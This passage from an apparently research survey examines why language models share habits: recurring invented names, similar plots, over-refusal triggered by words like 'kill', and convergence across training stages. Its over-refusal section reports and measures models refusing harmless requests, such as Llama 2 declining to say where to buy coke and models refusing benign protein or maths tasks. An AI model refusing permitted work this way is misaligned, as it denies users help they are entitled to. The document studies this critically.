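Many people publish what a chatbot writes without changing the names, so the names have spread. Cole reports that the software engineer Daniel May found Elias Thorne listed on Amazon as the author of alternative cancer handbooks, a book on Greek mythology and a psychological thriller. 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* describes Research Gold, a company that sold AI-generated medical research as human work and listed an Elena Vasquez as its founder. The company stopped listing her after 404 Media reported on it.

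Brzozowski and Chung found the largest case on Zenodo, a research archive run by the physics laboratory CERN. Anyone with a free account can upload a paper there and get a DOI, a permanent identifier that academic databases use. Brzozowski and Chung searched for two journal titles that don't appear in Crossref, the main register of academic publications, and found 1,655 records of fabricated papers. The records list publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but the DOI registry's timestamps show that 99% were registered in March and April 2026.

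Elena Vasquez is the most frequent author, with 77 papers, although Brzozowski and Chung hadn't searched for her name. Her prominence suggests that a Claude model, or text derived from one, played some part. It is weak evidence about the rest of the collection, since she appears on fewer than 5% of the records and the other leading authors, such as Liam Chen with 74 papers, are not known favorites of any model. As of May 2026, the academic search engine Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the records.

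Brzozowski and Chung propose using such names to work out which model wrote a text and when. The dating would be imprecise, because in their own data from the research network ResearchGate, surnames associated with Claude, Gemini and GPT all became more common in December 2025 rather than when each company released its model. One paper on ResearchGate lists both Aris Thorne and Elena Vasquez as authors. Brzozowski told 404 Media that the method may also become less accurate as text containing these names enters the training data of every new model.

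### Whether the plots are alike too

Stories with different character names can still follow the same plot. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the opening of a Franz Kafka story in which a man asks a policeman for directions. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give up and turns away. In 50 of GPT-4's 100 continuations, the policeman tells him to take the second left, and 16 mention a bakery as a landmark.

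To measure such repetition, Xu and colleagues cut stories into short segments and had a model write 20 new continuations from each point. They scored segment $i$ by how rarely its events turned up in the continuations:

$$SG_i = \frac{-\sum_{j<i} \lambda^j \log p_{i,j}}{\sum_{j<i} \lambda^j}$$

Here $p_{i,j}$ is the share of continuations with a similar event, among those written from the first $j$ segments. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.9 gives more weight to continuations written from less of the story. A higher score means a less predictable event. The scores correlated moderately (0.55) with how surprising four human readers found each segment.

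Llama 3's stories scored only 0.6 to 1.6 points higher when GPT-4 wrote the continuations than when Llama 3 did. Human stories scored more than 6 points higher than Llama 3's. The two models therefore repeat each other's plots almost as much as their own. But models wrote all the continuations, so the scores measure how poorly models predict human stories, not how much human stories resemble one another.

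D K and Hatzel made that comparison using premises from the Reddit writing forum and the stories people had written for them. They gave the same premises to models. Human judges in India and Nigeria read sets of three stories on one premise and chose which of two was closer in plot to the third. Each set had two judges, who agreed 86% of the time.

| Reference story | Choice | Sets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
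| By a model | Same model or a person | 7 | Same model, 100% |
| By a model | Different model or a person | 28 | Different model, 91.1% |
| By a model | Same model or a different one | 18 | Same model, 88.9% |
| By a person | A model or another person | 11 | Model, 72.7% |

The second row is the best evidence of similarity between families, though some of its comparisons may involve two versions of OLMo. The third row shows that each model also has plots of its own. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* describes another study that found both shared and model-specific habits. AI stories generally had tidy plots and explained their themes too much, while ChatGPT overused dream sequences and Gemini described characters at length.

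The last row suggests that a person's story is usually closer to a model's than to another person's. The row covers only 11 sets, so this could be chance, but you would also expect it if models write something like the average human story. If human stories are scattered around a central point, the average squared distance between two stories is twice the average squared distance from one story to the center. A story near the center is therefore closer to most human stories than another human story is.

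D K and Hatzel tested this on many more stories, with GPT-5 as the judge, and counted only its most confident answers. When compared with stories from four large models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, a person's story was closer to another person's than to a model's in only 6.8% of cases. With small OLMo models, the figure was 50%. The large models' plots therefore seem to be near the human average, while the small models' plots resemble one another but aren't close to what people write.

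Plots were harder to vary than names. D K and Hatzel had models take turns writing stories from the same premise, showing each model all the earlier stories and asking for one as different as possible. They measured similarity with a smaller model they had trained for that purpose. By this measure, each model repeated itself less, but the models' stories were still much closer to one another than to human ones.

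## Words that make models refuse or turn cautious

Language models share a habit of sometimes refusing or hedging a harmless request because it contains a word that usually appears in harmful ones, as when someone asks how to "kill" a computer process. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 would not say where to buy a can of coke because it treated the question as one about illegal drugs. Researchers call this over-refusal, and this section calls the words that cause it trigger words. Some models also fail to repeat certain tokens, but that is a different problem that has more to do with tokenizers.

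### The first tests

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions written by hand, 25 for each of ten types. The types include words with two meanings, figures of speech ("How do I make my wife explode with laughter?"), violence in video games, and private details of fictional characters. The test also includes 200 unsafe questions with similar wording, such as one about killing a person, to catch models that answer everything.

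Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, and a small Mistral model fully refused 0.8%, though it fully refused only 23.5% of the unsafe questions. The models refused different kinds of safe questions. Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 that used violent words in a safe context such as a game, while GPT-4 fully refused none of them. GPT-4 refused 13 of the 25 questions about fictional characters' private details, such as James Bond's social security number.

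Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built the *OR-Bench* test set automatically. They had a model write harmful requests and turn them into harmless ones that still looked suspicious, and three other models voted on which of these were safe. They then tested 32 models from eight families on the resulting 80,000 requests. Models that refused harmful requests more often also refused harmless ones more often, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

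Cui and colleagues also made a harder set of about 1,300 requests that several leading models had refused. Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of these and Gemini 1.5 Pro 88%, while GPT-4o refused only 7%. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because the researchers chose requests that models had already refused. That selection also guarantees some agreement between models, so the hard set is poor evidence that models agree.

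### How a word becomes a trigger

Röttger and colleagues attributed the refusals to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to particular words instead of the meaning of the whole request. In safety training, developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals. Suppose 1,000 of the training requests contain "kill" and 980 of those are harmful. A model that refused every request containing "kill" would be right 98% of the time, so learning to recognize the 20 harmless ones would improve its accuracy only slightly. Röttger and colleagues couldn't check this explanation because Meta and Mistral had not published their training data.

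In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took a version of Llama 3 already altered to refuse very little and trained it on harmful requests paired with refusals. They also had GPT-4o rewrite each request to be harmless while keeping as much of the wording as possible. The model refused 3.6% of these harmless versions before training and 100% afterward.

That result alone is weak evidence, since a model trained only on refusals might refuse everything. For a stronger test, the researchers ran the training again with ordinary requests and helpful answers mixed in. The model refused 71% of the harmless versions, but only 45% of loose paraphrases that dropped some details. It refused requests more often when their wording was closer to that of the harmful examples. That wording included everyday phrases such as "Can you help me", so even phrases that don't sound dangerous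 can trigger refusals.

The kind of harmless example matters more than the number. The model still refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems when trained with about 22,000 general-purpose examples, but only 1% when trained with 248 harmless examples that resembled the harmful ones. On the hard OR-Bench requests, the 248 examples lowered refusals from nearly 100% to 59%, still far above the 17% before training. The model also became slightly less reliable at refusing harmful requests. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can miscount, but not by enough to explain differences this large.

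### Current models, filters and instructions

Newer models answer nearly all the XSTest questions. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, August 2026) tested six models on several collections of harmless requests, including FalseReject, a newer collection of requests that look harmful but aren't. Two models from other companies judged each reply. The table gives the percentage of requests each model refused in its own words.

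| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard set | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

Over-refusal has therefore declined on the oldest test but persists on harder ones. A model's over-refusal rate is hard to predict from its developer, since the rate for Anthropic's Opus 5 is much closer to that of Google's Gemini 3 Flash than to that of Anthropic's Haiku 4.5.

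The table leaves out requests blocked by filters, which are separate programs that companies run to check requests or replies. A filter blocked 17.4% of the hard OR-Bench requests sent to Opus 5, almost three times as many as the model itself refused. Jordan could separate the two because the service returns a code when a filter acts. Someone who counted only unanswered requests would have attributed the filter's blocks to the model.

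Refusals caused by a safety filter can easily be mistaken for a strange aversion in the model. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes a harmless test in which models chose between a sure option and a gamble. In one version, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. These refusals came from a safety filter that gives no reason, and the earlier Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never refused. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tested how well 20 models simulate environments in text, all 3,696 refusals by providers came from four Claude models. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the four, refused 374 of 526 items about code but only 11 of 334 about games. Similarly, a filter that blocks one person's name would look like an aversion to that name, even if the model had none.

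Instructions in the system prompt, the text a developer places before the conversation, can also cause refusals. When Röttger and colleagues removed Llama 2's original system prompt, which stressed safety, the model's rate of full refusals to safe questions fell from 38% to 14%. Adding a safety prompt to Mistral raised its rate from 0.8% to 9.6%. Llama 2's remaining 14% is better evidence of a learned aversion, because neither a system prompt nor an outside filter explains it.

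### Whether models refuse the same requests

*FalseReject* (2025), which introduced the collection of that name, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the requests that GPT-4.5 refused, and that GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of those that Claude refused. Two models that each refuse many requests will refuse some of the same ones by chance, so how much this overlap means depends on how often each model refuses overall.

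If GPT-4.5 refused 400 of 1,000 requests, the two percentages imply that Claude refused 348 and that both refused the same 268. Unrelated refusals would overlap on only about 139 requests (400 × 0.348). But if GPT-4.5 refused 750, Claude must have refused about 653, and both about 503. Unrelated refusals would then overlap on about 490 requests, almost as many as the 503.

Cohen's kappa expresses this correction as a single number:

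$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of requests that the models either both refuse or both answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance given their refusal rates. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In the first case, the models agree on 78.8% of requests, compared with 53.0% expected by chance, so kappa is 0.55. In the second case, kappa is 0.06.

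Models can agree on what to refuse more often than chance simply because some requests look more dangerous than others. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) addressed this with 141 requests about protein design, grouped in threes. Each group posed the same kind of task for a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous microbe, and one from a toxin or tightly regulated organism. Refusal rates for the 19 models ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. Claude models, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 Mini had similar patterns of refusal, mainly because they all refused more as the danger rose, which developers presumably intended.

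The harmless human proteins are a better test for quirks, and the models differed greatly on them. Kimi K2.6 refused 92% of these requests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% and GPT-5.5 refused 58%, while most of the others refused less than 7%. The models also refused different tasks. Across all levels of danger, GPT-5.5 refused 97% of requests for data-analysis scripts, while three earlier Claude models refused about half of those and far more of the design tasks. Weidener and colleagues suspect that many of the Claude refusals came from filtering rather than from the model, so part of this difference may not reflect how the models themselves behave.

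Weidener and colleagues also report that DeepSeek R1's refusals were negatively correlated with those of the Claude models, and call the two approaches irreconcilable. This overstates the evidence, because R1 refused about two of 705 requests by their strict count. The correlation may largely reflect off-topic or cut-off replies, which another of their definitions counts as refusals.

### Which words models react to

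The most direct comparison of trigger words is *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026). The researchers studied five sizes of Qwen3.5 and one model each from Llama, Gemma and Phi. They ran these open-weight models themselves, so no company's filter could interfere. In each model, they found a pattern of internal activity that appeared when they added a harmful word to a request and was associated with refusal. They then added tens of thousands of words, one at a time, to requests and measured how strongly each word produced the pattern.

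Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes had the highest scores. The models' word rankings correlated at 0.29 to 0.81, with the Qwen models agreeing most among themselves. Sixty words were in the top 1% for all eight models, far more than expected by chance. Even if the five Qwen models count as one, four unrelated rankings of 70,000 words would share an average of only 0.0007 words in their top 1% (70,000 × 0.01⁴).

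The scores also predicted behavior. When Zhang and colleagues added the ten highest-scoring words to harmless requests that Qwen3.5-4B almost always answered, refusals rose by 37 percentage points more than when they added neutral words. In nearly all of these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. An unexplained slur at the end of a question changes the question's apparent meaning, so some of this caution is more reasonable than refusing to kill a computer process.

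A word's effect also depends on the request around it. In Qwen3.5-4B, "bomb" scored higher than 97% of words when added to harmless requests that the model tended to refuse, but higher than only 70% when added to requests it normally answered. The two rankings had a correlation of just 0.32, so a list of trigger words describes a model only roughly.

### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

A model can refuse a request it has understood correctly. When asked how to kill time at the airport, Llama 2 declined to promote harmful activities and then suggested ways to pass the time. Jordan cites a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that found models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the tendency to refuse it.

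Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, examined the separation between refusal and moral judgment in four open-weight models. In OLMo 3, the pattern of activity associated with moral content was already present in the base model and changed only partly in post-training (a cosine similarity of 0.76 between the two stages). The base model had only a weak forerunner of the refusal pattern (a similarity of 0.155, compared with at most about 0.07 for most unrelated patterns), so post-training built most of the refusal mechanism.

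Reblitz-Richardson then swapped parts of the internal activity between 42 matched pairs of requests. In OLMo 3, refusal depended mainly on a narrow signal of harm, while moral judgment depended on much more than that. So a word such as "kill" could activate the harm signal even when the rest of the model's activity reflects an innocent meaning, though the experiment didn't test trigger words. Llama's refusals appeared to depend on broader moral content, and the result for Qwen was inconclusive.

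### How much is unexplained

Over-refusal is among the better understood quirks. Xue and colleagues produced it by training on refusals and reduced it with suitable counterexamples. Every major developer trains its models to refuse something, so independently trained models could develop it without any copying between them. The most widely shared trigger words are sexual terms and slurs, which are obvious subjects for safety training.

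It is harder to explain why a particular model reacts to one word more than another. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether safety training produced their rankings. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) provides 580 test requests labeled with the words that may cause refusal, which helps researchers find the words that trigger a model but not why they do.

Some triggers seem to depend on choices made for a single release. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested 16 older open-weight models by telling them to act as someone from a particular social group. This made only some of the models refuse harmless tasks. These refusals nearly disappeared in later Llama and Qwen models but were much more common in Gemma 2 than in Google's first Gemma models.

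## At which stage of training the shared answers appear

The Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints for its OLMo and Tülu models, so researchers can follow a single habit, such as answering "oak", from the base model through instruction tuning (SFT), preference tuning (DPO), and reinforcement learning. If one checkpoint lacks the habit and the next has it, the training between them either created the habit or brought it out. This method can identify the stage but not whether the data or the training procedure was responsible, because both change between stages.

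### One-word answers at each stage

Parikh gave the 96 One-Word Census requests to four sets of checkpoints, 20 times each, and scored the answers against those of the 105 models in the main study. The table gives the average surprisal in bits and, in parentheses, the share of answers that matched the 105 models' most common one. Lower surprisal means more conventional answers.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
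|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 (23%) | 2.44 (54%) | 2.18 (58%) | 2.15 (57%) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 (25%) | 3.74 (37%) | 3.36 (43%) | 3.26 (42%) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 (5%) | 5.62 (22%) | 5.75 (19%) | 5.92 (18%) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 6.81 (15%) | n/a | n/a | 3.57 (40%) |

The largest shift toward the shared answers happens during SFT in all three models with intermediate checkpoints. For OLMo 3.1 32B, SFT accounts for 3.44 bits of the 3.73-bit difference between the base and final models. The later stages moved Tülu slightly away from the shared answers.

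The scores can be compared only within a row, because Parikh ran these models locally, some at reduced numerical precision. The final Nemotron model scored 3.57 bits when run locally but 1.90 through a commercial service, and its favorite answers in the two setups matched in only 58 of the 96 categories.

The base models' scores are also too high, because a base model may continue "Name a tree" with another instruction or the start of an article instead of an answer. A word scores nearly 10 bits if none of the 105 models gave it. If a base model averages 1.5 bits when it names a tree but writes something irrelevant, at 9.7 bits, in 30% of its tries, its overall average is almost 4 bits. Instruction tuning could remove most of that excess just by teaching the model to answer, without changing which tree it prefers.

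To separate preferences from the ability to answer, Parikh read the models' probabilities directly. For each category, Parikh took the 105 models' most common answers, usually about six, and checked which one each checkpoint gave the highest probability. The base models gave the highest probability to the most common answer overall in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but the top answer's share of the combined probability of these answers rose from 44% to 58%.

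So base models already tend toward many of the answers that finished models give, and SFT makes them give those answers more consistently. However, the test covers only words that finished models often give, so a base model could still be more likely to give some other word.

### Longer answers at each stage

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Alexandrine Fortier, Hazel Chen and Peter West applied the same method to longer answers. They tested two sizes each of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, giving each model the 100 open-ended *Artificial Hivemind* requests 50 times and measuring how similar its answers to the same request were. The average cosine similarity was already between 0.71 and 0.81 after SFT, rose to between 0.80 and 0.84 after DPO, and barely changed after reinforcement learning. The requests that produced the most repetitive answers after SFT also did so after the later stages.

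Fortier and colleagues conclude that most of the convergence comes before preference tuning. This fits OLMo better than Tülu. DPO raised the similarity by about 0.03 in the OLMo models but by about 0.09 in the Tülu models, which had scored 0.71 and 0.73 after SFT. Schaeffer and colleagues found median scores of 0.70 and 0.72 for answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. If the scores are comparable, a typical pair of Tülu answers after SFT may have shared little more than a topic and a format. The comparison leaves out the base models, so it doesn't measure how much of the similarity SFT added.

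### Training a model to write metaphors

To find out whether SFT creates preferences or uses existing ones, Fortier and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 examples from LIMA, a small instruction-tuning dataset that contains no metaphors. They added 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [image]" to the training data, avoiding the five topics they planned to test and the images they expected to see.

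The trained model wrote 100 metaphors for each of the five topics. It most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow, language to a map and hope to a compass. On average, the most common image made up 39% of the metaphors on its topic. The 30 training examples taught the model only the format and contained none of these images, so the images presumably came from pretraining. However, Claude wrote those examples, and their style might have nudged Llama toward images that chatbots often use. Training on metaphors written by people would be a cleaner test.

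In separate training runs, the researchers added one more metaphor per topic, paired with the exact request used later in the test. When this metaphor used the image the model already used most, that image's average share rose from 39% to 69%. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12% of the metaphors. When it used food, as in "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", the new image never appeared, and the model usually still described time as a river.

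The failure of the sandwich is striking because the model trained on it 14 times, once in each pass through the training data. These runs trained only a small set of added weights, but the results were similar when the researchers trained all the weights.

SFT did introduce the sandwich when the training data contained five to seven copies of it. Fortier and colleagues' conclusion that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it therefore holds only when the new example is rare. They regard even one copy as a strong test, since models converge on many requests that don't appear in their training data. Five copies is also a large share of a dataset with fewer than a thousand examples. The experiment doesn't show whether the number of copies or their share of the data matters, so it's hard to say how many copies would have the same effect in a commercial dataset with millions of examples.

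### What base models say when prompted like assistants

Fortier and colleagues also tested the base models of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B without any tuning. When the prompt was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the models used varied images, although some of the apparent variety came from messy text that the researchers' program misread. The researchers then added "Sure! Happy to help." before the prompt, as a chatbot might. Llama now compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors, while OLMo and Qwen compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

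The choice of metaphor depends heavily on the preceding text. When the prompt began with three clichéd metaphors, 99% of the continuations about time used a river or a thief. When it began with three less conventional metaphors, 29% did, and the rest used 26 different images.

Tuning can also change which image a model uses most often. Llama's base model most often compared language to a bridge, but after the researchers tuned it themselves, it most often used a map. OLMo 3's base model most often called time a thief, but all six sample answers that Fortier and colleagues print from its tuned checkpoints call it a river. Six answers are very few, but they suggest that post-training doesn't simply expose the base model's most common answer.

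It is unclear what in the pretraining text creates these preferences. Overall word frequency explains little, as "potato" and "carrot" showed and as Fortier and colleagues also found in a preliminary analysis. Which words follow a particular phrase, such as "time is a", probably matters more, but the researchers did not examine the pretraining text closely enough to test this.

Recent pretraining data also includes chatbot-written text. Given "Sure! Happy to help.", a base model may therefore continue as older chatbots did, with a preference partly copied from theirs. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge because its training data contained more chatbot text. Base models trained only on text from before ChatGPT would help separate the influence of human writing from that of chatbots.

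### Whether instruction tuning selects an existing pattern

In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West studied how much the preceding text affects random choices, such as digits and dice rolls. They gave 15 tasks to OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 checkpoints and started each reply with one of 100 openings, from "Yeet! The number is literally" to "According to my calculations, the number is". The base models' probabilities varied widely with the opening. After SFT, the probabilities were nearly the same whatever the opening.

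The researchers compared sets of probabilities by their mean squared difference, $d$. For each task, they looked for the base-model distribution that was closest on average to the distributions after SFT, and called it the seed. They then calculated a ratio:

$$r = \frac{\max_i\, d(\text{seed}, \text{SFT}_i)}{\max_j\, d(\text{seed}, \text{base}_j)}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ run over the openings. A low ratio means that every distribution after SFT is close to the seed, while at least one base-model distribution is far from it. The ratio was low across the tasks. Samanta and colleagues take this as evidence that SFT selects a pattern the base model already has. DPO and reinforcement learning then moved more probability onto the seed's main options. Their total probability ended at about 1.4 times its base-model level in OLMo 2 and 1.3 times in Tülu 3.

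This is weaker evidence for selection than it seems. The researchers chose the seed after seeing the tuned model's answers, and among 100 varied distributions, one is likely to be fairly close to almost any result. Predicting the seed before tuning would be a much better test, which they propose as future work.

They also found that a seed from one family's base model predicted the other family's answers after SFT. They describe the two training pipelines as completely independent, but both come from the Allen Institute. The match could therefore reflect similar post-training as well as similar base models.

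### Evidence that post-training introduces habits

"Serendipity" is harder to explain as a preference the base model already had. Parikh prompted OLMo 3.1 32B to pick a word about 200 times at each stage of training. "Serendipity" appeared in none of the base model's 199 valid answers. After SFT, it was the most common answer, making up 27 of 198 (14%). Its share fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning.

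A word that never appears in 199 answers could still have a probability of up to about 1.5%. The base model may therefore have slightly favored "serendipity", but SFT would have multiplied the word's probability at least ninefold. The word appears in 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples. In some of these, a made-up tool returns random words, most often "serendipity" (21 times). Those examples are a plausible source, but Parikh didn't train a model without them to test this.

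The open models also don't fully reproduce the pattern. The finished OLMo 3.1 32B produces "serendipity" 2% of the time, compared with 46% across the 105 models, and neither OLMo 3 7B nor Tülu 3 8B produced it in 50 tries at any stage. Whatever makes commercial models produce the word so often is either missing from these training pipelines or much weaker in them.

Ansari's finding that only the tuned models avoid round numbers also suggests that post-training introduces some habits. In the range 1 to 30, only three of 15 base models had the same favorite number as their tuned versions. However, Ansari gave the base models only one form of prompt. Samanta and colleagues' results suggest that a different opening might have revealed other preferences, perhaps including an avoidance of round numbers.

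Stronger evidence comes from *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026), which deliberately trained models toward one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism or collectivism. The training used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, with each answer reflecting one side. GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 each went through SFT 12 times, once toward each side of six such differences. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions, even when they had originally leaned the other way. The preference also carried over to subjects left out of the training and to answers in the models' own words.

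This is compatible with the sandwich result because the amounts of training were so different. Dierking and colleagues used a whole dataset that pushed in one direction, and they asked models to choose between two sensible answers. At least one of their starting models, GPT-4.1 mini, had also been through post-training. The experiments show that post-training can introduce a preference if the data push hard enough, while a few stray examples mostly strengthen preferences the model already has. An existing preference is the simpler explanation for "oak", since it's unlikely that every developer's post-training data push strongly toward the same tree. Post-training probably contributes more to "serendipity" and the avoidance of round numbers.

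### Shared answers to unfamiliar puzzles

Models can also agree on puzzles whose labels are arbitrary, so that they can't have learned a favorite solution from pretraining text. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave six open-weight models abstract logic puzzles of this kind, each with two, four or six valid solutions. Depending on the pair, two models favored the same solution in 63% to 91% of the puzzles, compared with about 30% expected by chance.

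The models' answers often matched those of a search method that starts with the item that has the fewest possible values and tries those values in the order listed. When Hou and Tang reversed the listed order for three of the models, the share of answers matching the method's new solution rose by 42 to 49 percentage points. The models therefore seem to share a way of working through the puzzle, though matching answers don't prove that they carry out this search internally.

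The answers of OLMo 3 7B Think, a version trained to reason in writing, were already concentrated on one solution after SFT, and later stages made no clear difference. Hou and Tang didn't test its base model, so this pattern could have begun in pretraining or SFT.

The models could still find the other solutions, and nearly always did when an added clue left only a rarely chosen one. Dierking and colleagues, however, found that prolonged one-sided training made their models worse at taking the other side even when told to, mostly because the models could no longer recognize which answer expressed it. Post-training can therefore preserve or weaken a model's ability to give other answers, depending on how strongly it favors one.

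### Comparing a model with itself and with other models

Researchers disagree about whether SFT or DPO reduces variety more, partly because some measure repetition within one model and others measure agreement between models.

| Measure | Compared with | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal, OLMo 3.1 32B (bits) | 105 other models | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
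| Distance between OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 answers | Each other | n/a | 0.252 | 0.172 | 0.164 |
| Distinct groups among ten answers, Zephyr | Itself | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 | n/a |
| Variety kept, OLMo 3 Think | Itself | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Variety kept, OLMo 3 Instruct | Itself | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |

The Zephyr figures come from *The Alignment Tax* (2026), which followed a model built on Mistral 7B through training and grouped its answers to 200 questions by shared wording. The paper names DPO as the main cause of sameness because the share of questions with all ten answers in one group rose from 1.5% to 4.0% at that stage, or from three questions to eight. But the average number of groups fell about as much during SFT as during DPO, so the evidence doesn't show that either stage contributed more.

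*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares versions of OLMo 3 that share a base model. The Think version learned from the written reasoning of two teacher models and lost most of its variety during SFT. The Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources and lost less by the end of SFT but more during DPO. The stage at which variety disappears therefore seems to depend on the data as well as the method. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model rather than the base model. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) also reports that the variety of the post-training data matters and that the loss can be worse in larger models.

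A third version of OLMo 3, RL-Zero, was trained with reinforcement learning but without SFT or DPO, and it kept 93% of the base model's variety. It had no training in writing stories, and its stories beat the base model's only about half the time, so it may have kept its variety there simply because it changed so little. The result therefore doesn't establish that reinforcement learning preserves variety.

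Some of the lost variety consists of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

The distances between OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 come from Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. They fell by about a third during DPO, which seems to show that preference tuning brings different models together. But the distance between two models also depends on how much each one varies. If distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, and all the embeddings have length 1, then for a given request

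$$D_{AB} = \frac{D_A + D_B}{2} + \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{2}$$

$D_{AB}$ is the average distance between an answer from model A and one from model B. $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the average distances between two answers from the same model, and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average embeddings of each model's answers. If both models start repeating themselves more, $D_A$ and $D_B$ shrink, and so does $D_{AB}$, even if $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are as far apart as before.

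Much of the fall in distance between the two families during DPO could be due to each model's answers becoming more repetitive. The distance between the families fell by 0.080 between SFT and DPO. Over the same stage, in Fortier and colleagues' data, the average distance between answers from the same model fell by 0.064 for the smaller OLMo and Tülu models. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different requests and embedding models, but it suggests that a falling distance between models is poor evidence that their typical answers have moved closer.

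Answers from the same model can become more alike while answers from different models become less alike. Qiu and colleagues found this when they compared how common the words were in answers from 15 open-weight models released from 2024 to 2026. On this measure, the distance between answers fell from 0.097 to 0.080 within the same model but rose from 0.138 to 0.183 between different models. During post-training, the OLMo and Tülu models also diverged in how they opened and closed their answers and in whether they used headings, even as their answers became more similar in meaning.

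The Census, which ignores style, shows only small changes after SFT, so for one-word answers, most of the movement toward other models comes at SFT. For longer answers, DPO clearly adds repetition, but it is uncertain how much it adds to agreement between different developers' models. Comparing OLMo and Tülu can't resolve this, because the same institute post-trained both.

### Two DeepSeek models from one base

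DeepSeek's models show how much training after the base model can change a commercial system. DeepSeek V3-0324 is fairly conventional in the Census, at 1.61 bits. V3.2 was developed from it through further training and a new reinforcement-learning recipe, without a separate pretraining run. It scores 3.23 bits, the third-highest of the 105 models. A typical answer from V3.2 is therefore about a third as likely among the other models as one from V3-0324.

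V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in seven. V3.2 sometimes named Esperanto or Swahili as a language and the Charleston as a dance. Parikh also found the gap when running an earlier version of the test with both models on the same host, so differences between hosting services don't explain it.

Most of the gap comes from how widely V3.2's answers vary. At a temperature of zero, the scores were 1.48 and 2.03 bits, so the gap shrank from 1.62 bits to 0.55. The two models had the same most common answer in 56 of the 96 categories. The later training mostly made V3.2 less likely to repeat its most common answers, but it also replaced some of them. The shared base model therefore did not determine how conventional the answers of the models trained from it would be.

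## How rewards and human ratings produce the same habits

In theory, training on rewards should usually make a model's answers less varied. It can turn a slight preference among raters into an answer that the model gives almost every time. Two developers' models can settle on the same answer if their starting models and raters have similar biases. DeepSeek V3.2's answers, however, became more varied after training that included reinforcement learning.

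### What reward training aims for

In RLHF, the developer trains a model to earn high scores but penalizes it for moving far from the model it started as. For a given request, training tries to maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y) R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the trained model gives answer $y$, $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability, and $R(y)$ is the reward. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models match. As RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* explains, this term penalizes the trained model for favoring answers the starting model would rarely give. $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength.

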